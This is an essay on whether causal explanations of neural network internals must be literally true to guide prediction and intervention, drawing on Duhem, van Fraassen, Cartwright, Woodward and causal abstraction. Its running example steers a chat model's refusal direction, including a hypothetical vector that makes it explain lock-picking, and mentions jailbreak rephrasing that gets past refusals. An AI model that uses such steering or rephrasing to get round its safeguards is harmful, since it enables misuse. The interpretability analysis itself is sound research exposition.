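# Must a causal explanation of an AI model's internals be literally true to be used for prediction and intervention?

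## What researchers explain inside a neural network, and with what tools

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial-intelligence research that explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by picking out parts of a network and working out how those parts produce the behaviour. A typical causal explanation might be that one pattern of numbers stands for a concept, that a certain component copies the pattern forward, and that later components turn it into a word. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four senses of the field's name, of which the strictest requires a claim about causal mechanisms and the widest covers all research on interpreting AI models.

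Causal accounts of a network's internals are nearly always simplified, and some have alternatives that fit the same evidence. Engineers still use them to predict and change what a network does. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether scientists must believe a theory to rely on it, and the same question now arises for language models.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a series of similar calculations called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using other numbers called weights, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function before the next layer uses them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are good enough, and the weights then stay fixed. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they vary with the input.

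In a language model the input is text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each position in the text has its own list of activations, often several thousand numbers long, and every layer adds something to that list. Leaving out a rescaling step, the list after layer $\ell$ is

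$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{(output of the attention heads)} + \text{(output of the MLP)}.$$

An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another, and each layer has many heads working in parallel. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that this design helps researchers interpret the network, because the list of numbers at any layer is the input plus everything earlier components have added, so they can ask what each component contributed.

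Anyone who has a neural network's weights can reproduce its whole calculation exactly, but this explains very little. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to recognise objects. Programmers understand the code that defines it, which takes fewer than a hundred lines. The trained network, however, has millions of weights, and a person who can inspect every one of them still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to the length of the description needed. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although the game can go 255,168 different ways, but nobody has found anything comparably short for Go. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) makes a similar point about language models. One could in principle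 write a whole model as a single enormous function, but the formula would be useless for explaining what the model did in a particular case.

An explanation that a person can use has to leave out most of the network. Physicists can predict a gas's behavior well from its temperature and pressure, without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a similar approach would work for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and each brain cell may be unique. The same worry applies to the weights of a large network. Researchers have been able to explain some small networks, though. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). Researchers found that it used a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, where a person would add and carry.

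### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A typical neuron, which is one number in one layer, responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns spread over many activations. They call a pattern a feature when they take it to stand for one property or concept. Usually the pattern is a direction, a fixed list of numbers $\phi$, and the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present in the activations $h$. A space of a few thousand dimensions has only a few thousand directions at right angles to one another, but it has vastly more that are nearly so. The superposition hypothesis is that a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store far more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them. Barez and colleagues stress that this is a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed responses can also arise where features do not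 outnumber neurons. They treat the idea that concepts are directions as an approximation that works in some settings.

Finding features by hand is slow, and the usual way to automate it is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then adds up the matching directions to give a reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises

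$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction, the second grows as more features become active, and $\lambda$ sets the trade between them. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and gives it a label. The rewriting loses information, sometimes a great deal. In one test that Sharkey and colleagues report, researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, and the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model with a tenth of its training compute. The dictionary also depends on the text that the autoencoder learned from. Autoencoders that had seen only general training text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while ones that had seen chat-formatted text had it. A missing feature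 may therefore mean only that someone chose the wrong data.

Features describe what is present in the activations, and a circuit is meant to describe what the network does with it. Researchers draw the computation as a graph, with components or features as nodes and flows of information as edges. A circuit is the part of the graph that they consider responsible for one task. The standard example is the mechanism that lets a transformer continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. An early attention head records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C is marked as "preceded by B". At the second B, a later head, called an induction head, attends to the position marked in that way and copies C forward. According to Barez and colleagues, these two kinds of head are enough for the behaviour in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, but the mechanism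 is more complicated in larger models. They add that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour under study. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a stricter standard that requires the complete path from input to output, by which induction heads are only one stage of an explanation.

### Three ways to intervene

Observing activations reveals correlations. To find causes, researchers change something in the network, and many follow an idea from the philosophy of science called interventionism. Millière and Buckner summarise it as follows: X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. Researchers cannot hold everything else fixed in a brain, but they can in a network, by overwriting a number and letting the calculation continue.

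Suppose a user asks a chat model "How do I pick a lock?" and the model begins its reply with "Sorry" with probability 0.95. For "How do I pick a melon?" the probability is 0.02. A researcher suspects that one attention head in the ninth layer causes this difference by moving information about whether the object is dangerous from the word "lock" or "melon" to the end of the question, where the model computes the first word of its reply.

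She might begin with ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. She replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts and asks about the lock again. The probability of "Sorry" falls from 0.95 to 0.30, so the effect size, which is the score on the normal run minus the score on the altered run, is $0.95 - 0.30 = 0.65$. The head therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't show what it was carrying. Perhaps later layers need some ordinary value from that head, whatever its content, and malfunction without it. A small effect would not have shown that the head was irrelevant either, because networks often have redundant pathways that can do the same job. And as Millière and Buckner note, the same neurons help represent many things, so ablating some of them disturbs more than the function under study.

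In an interchange intervention, also called patching, the researcher runs the melon question, saves the head's output, and puts the saved value into a run on the lock question. The probability of "Sorry" drops to 0.10. When she does the reverse swap, the model apologises and refuses the melon question. This is better evidence than the ablation gave her, because the network itself produced the swapped values on normal inputs, and because the replies changed in the direction that her account predicts. But patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts, as Sharkey and colleagues explain for a similar case. Both of her prompts ask how to do something, so patching a component that detects requests for instructions would show no effect, even if every refusal depended on it. The prompts also differ in more than danger, since locks are metal and melons are fruit, and she cannot determine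 from a single pair which difference the head was carrying.

Steering needs no second prompt at the moment of use. The researcher gathers a few hundred questions that the model refuses and a few hundred similar ones that it answers, averages the layer's activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector $v$. On later runs she replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. With a large enough $\alpha$ the model refuses to discuss melons, and with a negative one it explains how to pick the lock. This example is invented, but it resembles experiments from 2024, described by Barez and colleagues, in which a direction built this way moved chat models towards or away from refusal. They take such a result as evidence of causal influence but warn against reading it as an explanation. The added vector may shift several features at once or work through pathways that the network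 does not normally use for the task. Success also does not show that the model represents refusal only in this place.

### Three uses of one account

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. These uses have quite different requirements. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts them with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions about association, intervention and what would have happened in a single case. The paper's running example is also refusal, so it fits the lock-picking model.

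To predict refusals on new inputs, an engineer can measure the strength of the supposed danger feature before the reply begins and forecast a refusal when it is high. This requires the feature to correlate with refusals on the new inputs as well as the old, but the feature need not cause anything. Millière and Buckner use the example of block letters thrown into a pond to show how information can be readable without being used. With the right apparatus, someone could work out the word from the ripples, though nothing in the pond uses that information. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues hold that a good correlation allows a researcher to say that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

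An engineer needs more than correlations to choose an intervention. If a hardware shop wants the model to answer its customers' questions about locks, she has to know what will happen if she turns the feature down. She can't learn this from correlations, because the feature might be only a side effect of whatever causes the refusals. Experiments can show her what happens under the conditions she tests, but they don't alone show that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the refusals.

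Researchers also try to explain what caused a particular past act. For example, the model gave a burglar instructions that it should have refused to give, and the engineer wants to know which change inside the network would have made it refuse that same prompt. Joshi and colleagues call claims of this sort largely unverifiable without specially controlled data. But if she has kept the prompt, the weights and the random draws, she can rerun the model with an activation overwritten and see whether it refuses. Joshi and colleagues accept in their own worked example that this answers the question for that one run. However, several different changes might each have restored the refusal, and the rerun does not show which of them was the cause, or whether the activation she overwrote ever represented danger. Her averages over hundreds of other prompts help little, because an explanation that is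 right about most refusals can be wrong about this one.

### An account that has passed its tests

Suppose the engineer's account correctly predicted 96 of the 100 replies she had set aside, the swaps changed the answers as expected, and steering worked in both directions. She still suspects that the account doesn't quite describe what the network does. The model still refused 30 per cent of the time with the head ablated, so something else also produces refusals. The danger feature also rises on harmless questions about museums, and she can't see why. More testing might remove these doubts, but Barez and colleagues hold that several competing explanations can remain consistent with all the observations even after extensive experiments and mathematical analysis.

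If the account is wrong somewhere she has not looked, she may get no warning, since a steering vector that stops working raises no error message. If she discarded the account, she would have only tests of outward behaviour, which did not prevent last Tuesday's failure. She could take the account literally and believe that the head carries information about danger. She could use it as an instrument, relying on it to answer certain questions while believing nothing in particular about the head. Or she could try to show that it is a faithful simplification of the network, which researchers call a causal abstraction. Meanwhile, one person is waiting for a monitor that flags risky conversations, the hardware shop wants its steering vector, and the company's lawyers want a paragraph on what went wrong last Tuesday. She has the same account to offer all of them.

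## What it means to take a causal account literally

Someone who takes the engineer's account of refusals literally believes that the parts and steps it names, from the danger feature to the layers that produce "Sorry", exist in the network and work as described.

Philosophers separate what such a belief means from whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* lays out two conditions that Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of scientific realism, sets for understanding a theory literally. The theory's claims must be statements that can be true or false, and no interpretation may explain away a thing whose existence the theory implies. A colleague who proposes that "danger feature" is only shorthand for "whatever raises the rate of refusals" has replaced the account with a safer one without judging the original. Someone who keeps the original meaning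 can still take any of four attitudes to the account.

### Four attitudes to one account

The most demanding attitude toward a causal account is to believe that every claim in it is literally true. In one respect this is easier for a network than for an atom, because the head is a block of weights in a file and nobody doubts that it exists. The doubtful claims are that the numbers it moves represent danger rather than, say, tools, and that the later layers use those numbers as the account describes.

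Someone who believes an account is approximately true thinks its claims are close to right and would correct the errors if she could. For example, the account might put the head's effect on the probability of "Sorry" at 0.65, when the effect measured on fresh prompts is 0.61. In *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism*, the philosopher James Woodward calls such theories "truthlike" within a particular domain. Newton's theory of gravity is truthlike for weak gravitational fields because it gives very accurate answers there, but it fails for strong ones. Woodward doubts that anyone can define closeness to the truth without looking at the particular theory and its claims.

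Truth with idealisations is different, because an idealisation is a deliberate falsehood, kept to make a model simpler or more usable. The engineer might write that refusals come from this head alone, knowing that the model still refuses 30 per cent of the time without it. The claim isn't nearly true, but she believes the rest of the account and has no plans to correct this part, because it lets her follow one route through the network at a time.

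Someone who uses a causal account instrumentally relies on its answers to a certain set of questions, its query class, without believing its claims about the network's parts. She need not think those claims false. In *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism*, Musgrave sorts antirealists into those who call all science false, those who adopt an unusual theory of truth, and those who grant that some science might be true but deny that truth is its aim. An instrumental user can take the third position and leave open whether the account is true.

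These attitudes may look identical until something goes wrong. Suppose the danger feature is just as strong for "How do I pick a hammer?", which the model answers without complaint. If the engineer took the account literally, she has to change it or give it up. If she thought it approximately true, she will want to know how large the resulting errors are. If she treated it as an idealisation, she checks whether the discovery affects a claim she meant seriously. If she used it as an instrument, she only has to check whether the query class included questions about hammers.

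### Theories as instruments

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic defence of treating theories as instruments in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He held that a physical theory is a set of mathematical propositions, derived from a few principles, that represents experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible, but explains nothing. He argued from history that when physicists abandoned a theory, they usually kept the equations that summarised experiments and dropped the account of hidden matter behind them. He still cared about truth, and thought that a theory, as it improves, comes to arrange the laws in something like their natural order, though he admitted that physics itself could not prove this.

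In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen agreed with realists that theories make literal claims about unobservable things, but he distinguished accepting a theory from believing it. To accept a theory is to commit to working within it and to believe only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. That includes observable events nobody will ever measure, so acceptance goes far beyond the data. It still goes less far than believing the theory is true, and van Fraassen argued that taking the smaller risk doesn't oblige anyone to take the larger one. A physicist who accepts atomic theory without believing it can calculate and talk exactly as a believer does. On this view, Robert Millikan filled in a number that the theory had left open when he measured the charge of the electron, and we don't also have to say that he found out something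 about an unobservable particle.

Van Fraassen's distinction between what people can perceive unaided and what they cannot transfers awkwardly to neural networks. He doesn't count looking through a microscope as observing a cell. Nobody can perceive an activation either, but anyone with the weights can compute it exactly, so it would be odd to be agnostic about whether the 212th number in layer nine is 1.7. It is more natural to be agnostic about whether the numbers stand for danger.

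Another difficulty is that an account that correctly predicts 96 replies out of 100 is not empirically adequate by the strict definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from the philosopher Richard Healey, who points out that scientists accept many theories they know to fail somewhere. The usual answer is that acceptance comes in degrees. That seems right, but the engineer then has to state which failures she will tolerate.

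### Useful falsehoods and real patterns

Two books from 2017 defend idealisations as more than a necessary evil. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough*, calls them felicitous falsehoods. The ideal gas model treats molecules as points that never attract one another. No gas is like that, but the model shows how pressure depends on temperature and volume, which would be hard to see in a description of every molecule. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, argues that scientists deliberately leave many falsehoods in their models because they want to understand particular causal patterns, and no human could follow all the causes at once.

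Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, describes a case in which false assumptions served engineers well. Brain–machine interfaces turn signals from the motor cortex into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, and for nearly three decades researchers decoded the signals with a simple rule from 1986. The rule assumes that a neuron's firing rate $r$ depends on the direction $\theta$ of the intended movement as

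$$r = b + m\cos(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the neuron's preferred direction, and that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly distributed. Neuroscientists now think both assumptions false. The resulting errors are obvious when someone reconstructs past movements from stored recordings. In live use they matter less, because the user's brain compensates for the bias that the uneven directions introduce. A falsehood can therefore be nearly harmless for one query class and damaging for another, although the decoder and the cortex are the same in both.

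Woodward accepts that many highly unrealistic models explain things, but for a different reason. In one of his examples, a model represents a fluid as particles hopping between the points of a hexagonal grid. The model is wildly wrong about what fluids are made of, but it gets some of the dependencies in a real fluid right, and he thinks those dependencies explain the fluid's behaviour. If he is right, an idealised account must be partly true, and its user should be able to say which part. Elgin doubts that one can always separate the true part and discard the rest, since the falsehoods may be what makes the pattern visible. Woodward's demand is more useful to an engineer who wants to intervene, because meeting it identifies which part of the account to test.

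In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett looked for a position between believing an account and merely using it. He proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. The rule is stated only in terms of single cells, but someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid with much less work, with an occasional mistake when a glider hits something. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind in people's behaviour. He also accepted that two observers might trace different patterns in the same noisy data, each with its own rate of error, and that there might be no further fact about which pattern was real.

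By Dennett's standard, the danger feature is real if mentioning it shortens the description of what the network does. This is a reasonable test of whether a pattern exists, but the pattern might still cause nothing, like a word that happens to appear in a pond's ripples. An engineer who wants to change the network's behavior by turning the feature down also needs evidence that the feature affects that behavior.

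Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, applies a related idea to the claim that a part of the brain represents something. Suppose someone finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach. She will probably call its currents 1s and 0s and its components logic gates, which helps her by applying a structure she already understands to the wiring. Her model is accurate if the wiring behaves as the model implies, whether or not the currents really represent numbers in a philosopher's strict sense. Richmond's view suggests that a literal reader and a sceptic could agree about every experiment on the ninth-layer head and disagree only about the words "stands for danger".

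### Accepting a cause

Cartwright (1983) offers the best case for a literal reading. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, she argued that the fundamental laws of physics are false and rejected belief in theoretical laws, but she defended belief in theoretical entities based on well-tested causal claims about particular physical processes.

Her complaint about laws appears in one of the book's essays. Cartwright, in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, takes the law of gravitation, by which two bodies attract each other with a force

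$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The law of gravitation gives the wrong force between two bodies that also carry electric charges. Between an electron and a proton, for example, the electric force is far stronger than gravity. A physicist can make the law true by adding "if no other forces are at work", but then it no longer covers nearly every case anyone wants to explain. A law must keep the same form whatever else is going on to be useful in explanations, but it would have to describe what happens in those other conditions to be true. Cartwright concluded that there is a trade-off between a law's truth and its explanatory power.

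Cartwright thought that a law may organise the facts without being true, but that a causal explanation is correct only if the cause exists. She put the yellowing leaves of a lemon tree down to an accumulation of water, which could have yellowed them only if it was there. Mayo (1986), in *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence*, quotes her conclusion: "There must be such water for the explanation to be correct."

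1. To accept a causal explanation is to accept that a particular thing brought about the effect.
2. Only things that exist can bring anything about.
3. Whoever accepts the explanation therefore accepts that the thing exists.

Cartwright applied this to electrons and molecules as well as to water. She added that causal claims have an advantage over laws because a controlled experiment can show whether they are right. If she is correct, an engineer who tells the company's lawyers that the danger feature caused a refusal is committed to the feature's existence and cannot later call it only a convenient way of talking.

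Van Fraassen can reply that accepting a theory is different from believing it. He would believe in the water, since anyone can see it. But when a physicist explains a track in a detector by citing an electron, she is speaking from within a theory she accepts, and on his view this doesn't show whether she believes in electrons. He adds that false theories can still explain things. Newton's theory of gravity explained the tides and Bohr's model of the atom explained the spectrum of hydrogen, though physicists now regard neither as true. Which event people call "the cause" also depends partly on what they wanted to know.

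The reply works only if there are two ways of accepting a causal explanation, and several philosophers have concluded that the three steps alone cannot settle the matter. Mayo calls the logical point uncontroversial, but thinks it only moves the dispute to when a causal explanation is correct. *Explanatory warrant for scientific realism* (2008) similarly holds that inference to a cause can be defined so that it is always valid, but so can inference to the best explanation generally, and the realist then has to find the evidence elsewhere.

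Mayo shows how hard it can be to identify a cause. Cartwright had discussed the physicist Jean Perrin, whose studies of very different phenomena gave similar values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Cartwright argued that it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the results to agree if each were an artefact of its experiment. Mayo accepts that the agreement rules out chance but denies that it picks out a particular cause. She compares it to a halo around somebody's head in a photograph. If the halo appears with different cameras and in different laboratories, it is not an accident of the film, but it might come from a mirror, a stained-glass window or psychic powers.

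Mayo's remedy is to require that $P(e \mid H)$ be high and $P(e \mid \text{not } H)$ very low, where $H$ is the causal hypothesis and $e$ the evidence. The engineer's swap between "lock" and "melon" does well on the first condition but badly on the second, since a head that carried "metal" might have changed the reply just as much. A better test would use prompts about spoons, which are metal but harmless, and poisonous mushrooms, which are dangerous but not metal. If the swap transferred refusals from the mushroom prompts but never from the spoon prompts, the result would be hard to explain unless the head carried danger or something very like it.

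Suárez (2005), in *Experimental Realism Defended*, accepts a moderate version of Cartwright's view, on which manipulating a thing gives an especially robust reason to believe causal claims about it, but later evidence can overturn that reason. *Cartwright's Realist Toil* agrees with Cartwright that causal explanations bring commitments, but argues that she was wrong to limit these commitments to entities, because this obscures how causal explanation is connected with laws.

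### What would happen under an intervention

On Woodward's account, an explanation shows what would have happened if something had been different, and a causal claim is true if intervening on the cause would change the effect in the way claimed. The explanation has to get these dependencies approximately right, along with the values of the quantities involved, but it can be badly wrong about the nature of the things it relates.

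He supports this with examples from history. J. J. Thomson, usually credited with discovering the electron, pictured electrons as spread evenly through the atom like plums in a pudding. He was wrong about that, but he did deflect electrons with electric and magnetic fields, and he was justified in concluding that they carry negative charge. Physicists of the late nineteenth century wrongly thought that light travelled through a mechanical ether, yet many of their generalisations about reflecting, refracting and polarising light were effectively correct. Cartwright's lemon-tree argument would rule out any explanation that names the ether as a cause. Woodward can explain which parts of the old optics deserved belief and why experimenters could depend on them.

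Woodward's view poses a problem for an instrumentalist about causal accounts. The causal content of an account that relates several variables is a collection of answers to questions of one form: if someone set $X$ to the value $x$ and held certain other variables fixed, what would $Y$ be? If the answers are right for every intervention, including interventions on the intermediate steps, then every causal claim in the account is true, and so the account is true in Woodward's sense. A person who relies on all these answers but says she doesn't believe the account can be withholding belief only about what the parts ultimately are.

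An instrumentalist about unobservable entities can use a theory without believing it, because a theory of electrons could be right about everything observable and wrong about electrons. With a causal account, the gap between using it and believing it shrinks as the query class grows, and closes when the class includes every intervention. Woodward says he doesn't much care whether people call his position realism or a non-standard instrumentalism. But he rejects the main commitments of traditional instrumentalists, who hold that theories are not true or false about unobservable things, do not explain, and imply nothing literally true about what would happen in other circumstances.

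An instrumentalist can respond by keeping the query class small, as most engineers already do. She can also deny that there are objective facts about what would have happened. Van Fraassen argues that such statements depend on what the speaker silently holds fixed. For example, "If Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion" is true if the speaker holds fixed that the fuse is connected to the gunpowder, but false if the speaker instead holds fixed that Tom is terrified of explosions, because he would then have disconnected the fuse first.

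This argument is weaker for networks than for Tom. An engineer's code specifies exactly which activations change and which calculations continue as normal, so anyone can run it and get the answer. But she still has to decide which change in activations counts as "turning danger down", and two engineers who decide differently may get different results from what sounds like the same intervention.

### Five commitments, from weak to strong

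The engineer can believe part of a causal account without believing all of it. Her possible commitments range from weaker to stronger, and each includes the ones before it.

1. **Observed behaviour:** the account fits the replies that she has recorded.
2. **New inputs:** it also predicts the replies to questions that nobody has tried yet, within some stated range.
3. **A stated set of interventions:** it also predicts what the model will do when she makes certain changes, such as ablating the head or adding the steering vector at a given strength.
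4. **The intermediate steps:** the network gets from question to reply through the steps described, so that changing any one of them affects the next as described.
5. **Being the only correct account:** no other account of the same behaviour is also correct.

An instrumental user can stop after any of the first three. A literal reading, like Woodward's kind of truth, also requires the intermediate steps to be correct. An account with invented steps might correctly predict what happens when someone swaps one question for another, and even when someone ablates the head, but it would still be false because it would wrongly predict the results of interventions on the steps themselves.

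Philosophers of biology disagree about whether a mechanistic explanation must be literally true. *Models, Mechanisms, and Coherence*, by Colombo, Hartmann and van Iersel, discusses the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. Carl Craver, a realist about mechanisms, denies that the equations alone explain the pulse, because they imply nothing about how the cell's membrane changes to let charged atoms through. He wants a "how-actually" model, which describes the real components, rather than a "how-possibly" model, which is a conjecture about them. Colombo and colleagues reply that in practice scientists call a model "how-actually" when the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for its rivals and passes some threshold. A model can meet that standard and still be false, so they see no need to believe it. They recommend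 judging a model by how reliably it guides people in dealing with the phenomenon and how well it fits other accepted knowledge.

Antirealists are right that the best-confirmed model may not be true. But by their own account, a good explanation lets us manipulate the system and answer many questions about what would happen if things were different. As those questions go into more detail about the mechanism, antirealists end up relying on the same dependencies that Woodward calls true. The two sides disagree most about models whose internals nobody has tested yet.

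Taking a causal account literally does not require believing that it is the only correct one. A doctor may describe the heart as a pump while a cell biologist describes the cells that contract, and both can be right. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the same holds for networks. They reject the idea that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and would judge each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. That is a good reason not to insist on a single correct account, but it does not justify accepting two accounts that contradict each other about the same intervention.

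### Ptolemy's planets

Ptolemaic astronomy shows how much these commitments can differ. In the *Almagest*, written around AD 150, Ptolemy described each planet as moving on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travelled round a larger circle centred near the Earth. The larger circle accounted for the planet's general progress through the stars, and the epicycle for the loops in which it seems to turn back. Astronomers used versions of this scheme for about fourteen centuries.

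Ptolemy's scheme fitted the recorded positions fairly well and predicted new ones, often to within a degree or two, which was enough for a navigator or an astrologer. It could be badly wrong about other properties of the same bodies. His account of the Moon gave good positions by bringing the Moon nearly twice as close at some times as at others, so its apparent width should have almost doubled. The real variation is about 14 per cent, and the mismatch was obvious to the naked eye. A person who relied on the account for the Moon's position and ignored what it implied about apparent size was using it purely as an instrument.

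Woodward's definition applies to planets even though nobody can intervene on them, because it requires only a clear answer to what would happen under an intervention. If the Sun disappeared, Mars would keep making its loops in Ptolemy's scheme, where its path doesn't depend on the Sun's presence, but would fly off in nearly a straight line in Newton's. Ptolemy's scheme gets the intermediate steps wrong too, because there are no epicycles and the loops come from the Earth's own motion. Colombo and colleagues give Ptolemaic models as a standard case of models that describe and predict a phenomenon without revealing its causes.

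Ptolemy showed that the Sun's apparent motion could come from an epicycle or from a single circle whose centre lies away from the Earth. The two constructions give exactly the same positions, so he could not have determined which was right by observing the Sun's position. He chose the single circle because it was simpler.

Ptolemy's scheme was approximately right about the planets' positions, but it was not approximately true by Woodward's standard, which concerns dependencies, because it left out the dependence of Mars on the Sun altogether. The epicycles were not idealisations either, at least for the many astronomers who believed that solid spheres carried the planets round, because an idealisation, such as treating molecules as points, is a deliberate falsehood. Other astronomers regarded the circles as devices for calculation. Duhem, in *To Save the Phenomena* (1908), agreed with them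 and judged that they had understood the logic of astronomical hypotheses better than Kepler and Galileo.

### Whether reliance requires belief

People who think that nobody can reasonably rely on an account without believing it may argue like this.

1. To rely on an account in a new case, a person needs a reason to expect its answer to be right there.
2. Success in old cases gives her such a reason only if something connects the old cases with the new one.
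3. Only the truth of the account could connect them.
4. So she has a reason to rely on the account only if she has a reason to believe that it is true.

The opposite argument starts from the questions that she will ask.

1. A person who relies on an account needs to expect right answers only to the questions in her query class.
2. If she tests the account on a representative sample of that class, its success in the sample is a reason to expect success in the rest.
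3. This reason is equally good whether or not the account is true of the network's parts.
4. So she can reasonably rely on a tested account, within its query class, without believing it.

Statistics supports the second argument up to a point. If the engineer drew her hundred test questions at random from those that customers ask, then 96 correct predictions suggest a success rate of roughly 90 to 99 per cent on the rest. That calculation doesn't depend on attention heads, and it would be the same for a forecaster who examined the questions and refused to reveal his method. So the claim that only a true explanation could connect old cases with new ones is too strong, and Ptolemy's predictions of planetary positions are a counterexample.

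There is a further problem with using belief in truth as the foundation. Let $T$ be the statement that the account is true and $A$ the statement that its answers in the query class are right. Since $T$ implies $A$,

$$P(T) \le P(A).$$

However much evidence she collects, believing the account can never be a safer bet than believing its answers. A defender of the first argument can reply by splitting the larger probability:

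$$P(A) = P(T) + P(A \text{ and not } T).$$

If a false account would hardly ever get new cases right, a user's confidence in its answers has to come from confidence in the account. This is the intuition behind the no-miracles argument, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were false. The two sides disagree about how often a false account would get new cases right, and that depends on the type of query. It may happen often for more questions of the sort that customers already ask, since many false accounts would answer them correctly. It is likely to happen much less often for interventions that nobody has tried on parts that nobody has examined.

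The second argument also has a weakness, because it depends on the test sample being representative. A burglar who rephrases his question until the model answers it falls outside that sample, so the engineer can't use the test to predict how the model will respond to him. She might reason that his question still has to pass through the ninth-layer head, and that the head will respond to danger however he words it. But that is a belief about an intermediate step, so she is now taking the causal account literally to predict cases her tests didn't cover.

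Using a causal account to intervene requires the dependency being used to be true, but not the whole account. Woodward notes that the ancient Greeks knew that willow bark relieves pain but not which substance in it was responsible. To treat pain, they needed to be right only that swallowing the bark relieved it, and they were. But they could not have told a patient whether the bark of an unfamiliar tree would also work without trying it.

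## When a simplified causal account is true of a network

A causal account can leave out nearly everything inside a network and still be true of it. Under the leading definition, causal abstraction, a simpler causal model is true of a network when the two respond alike to matching interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory of this relation and proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Woodward tests a causal claim by asking whether intervening on the cause would change the effect as claimed, and causal abstraction applies that test to a whole account at once.

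### Two routes to the same answer

A structural causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from those of other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. A neural network fits this description, with activations as the variables and the arithmetic of the layers as the mechanisms. The engineer's account of refusals fits it too, but has only a few variables, such as whether a request is dangerous and whether the model refuses.

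Comparing the network with the simpler model requires an alignment map, which assigns each variable of the simpler model its own group of activations and translates the group's values into values of the variable. Activations outside these groups are not part of the comparison. The map also translates interventions, so overwriting a whole group of activations counts as setting the matching variable.

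Let $N$ be the network, $A$ the account and $i$ an intervention on the network. Write $\tau$ for the translation of the network's states into the account's terms, and $\omega(i)$ for the matching intervention on the account. The account is an exact abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\text{run}(N_i)\big) = \text{run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention that the map covers. On the left, the engineer intervenes on the network, lets it finish and translates the result. On the right, she translates the intervention first and then runs the account. The two routes have to end in the same place.

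### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network takes three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and returns their sum. According to account 1, it first computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$. According to account 2, it first computes $b+c$ and then adds $a$. Both accounts give the right sum for every input, so nobody could choose between them from the network's inputs and outputs alone.

An interchange intervention can separate them. Take $(1,2,3)$ as the base input, the one the network is running on, and $(4,5,7)$ as the source input, from which the researcher copies the intermediate value. The accounts then predict

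$$\text{account 1: } (4+5)+3 = 12, \qquad \text{account 2: } 1+(5+7) = 13.$$

To run the experiment she has to find the intermediate value, and it may not sit in any one neuron. Let the network have a single hidden layer of two neurons,

$$h_1 = a+b-c, \qquad h_2 = 2c,$$

and let the output be $h_1+h_2$. The base input gives activations $(0,6)$ and the source input gives $(2,14)$. If she copies over only the first neuron, the output is $2+6=8$. If she copies only the second, it is $0+14=14$. Looking at single neurons, she would reject both accounts.

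She does better if she changes coordinates first. The combination $h_1+\tfrac12 h_2$ always equals $a+b$, and $\tfrac12 h_2$ always equals $c$. To set the first combination to its source value of 9 while keeping $c$ at 3, she sets both neurons to 6, and the output is 12. This procedure gives the output that account 1 predicts for every base and source, so account 1 is exactly true of this network. Researchers call the procedure a distributed interchange intervention because the variable is spread over several neurons.

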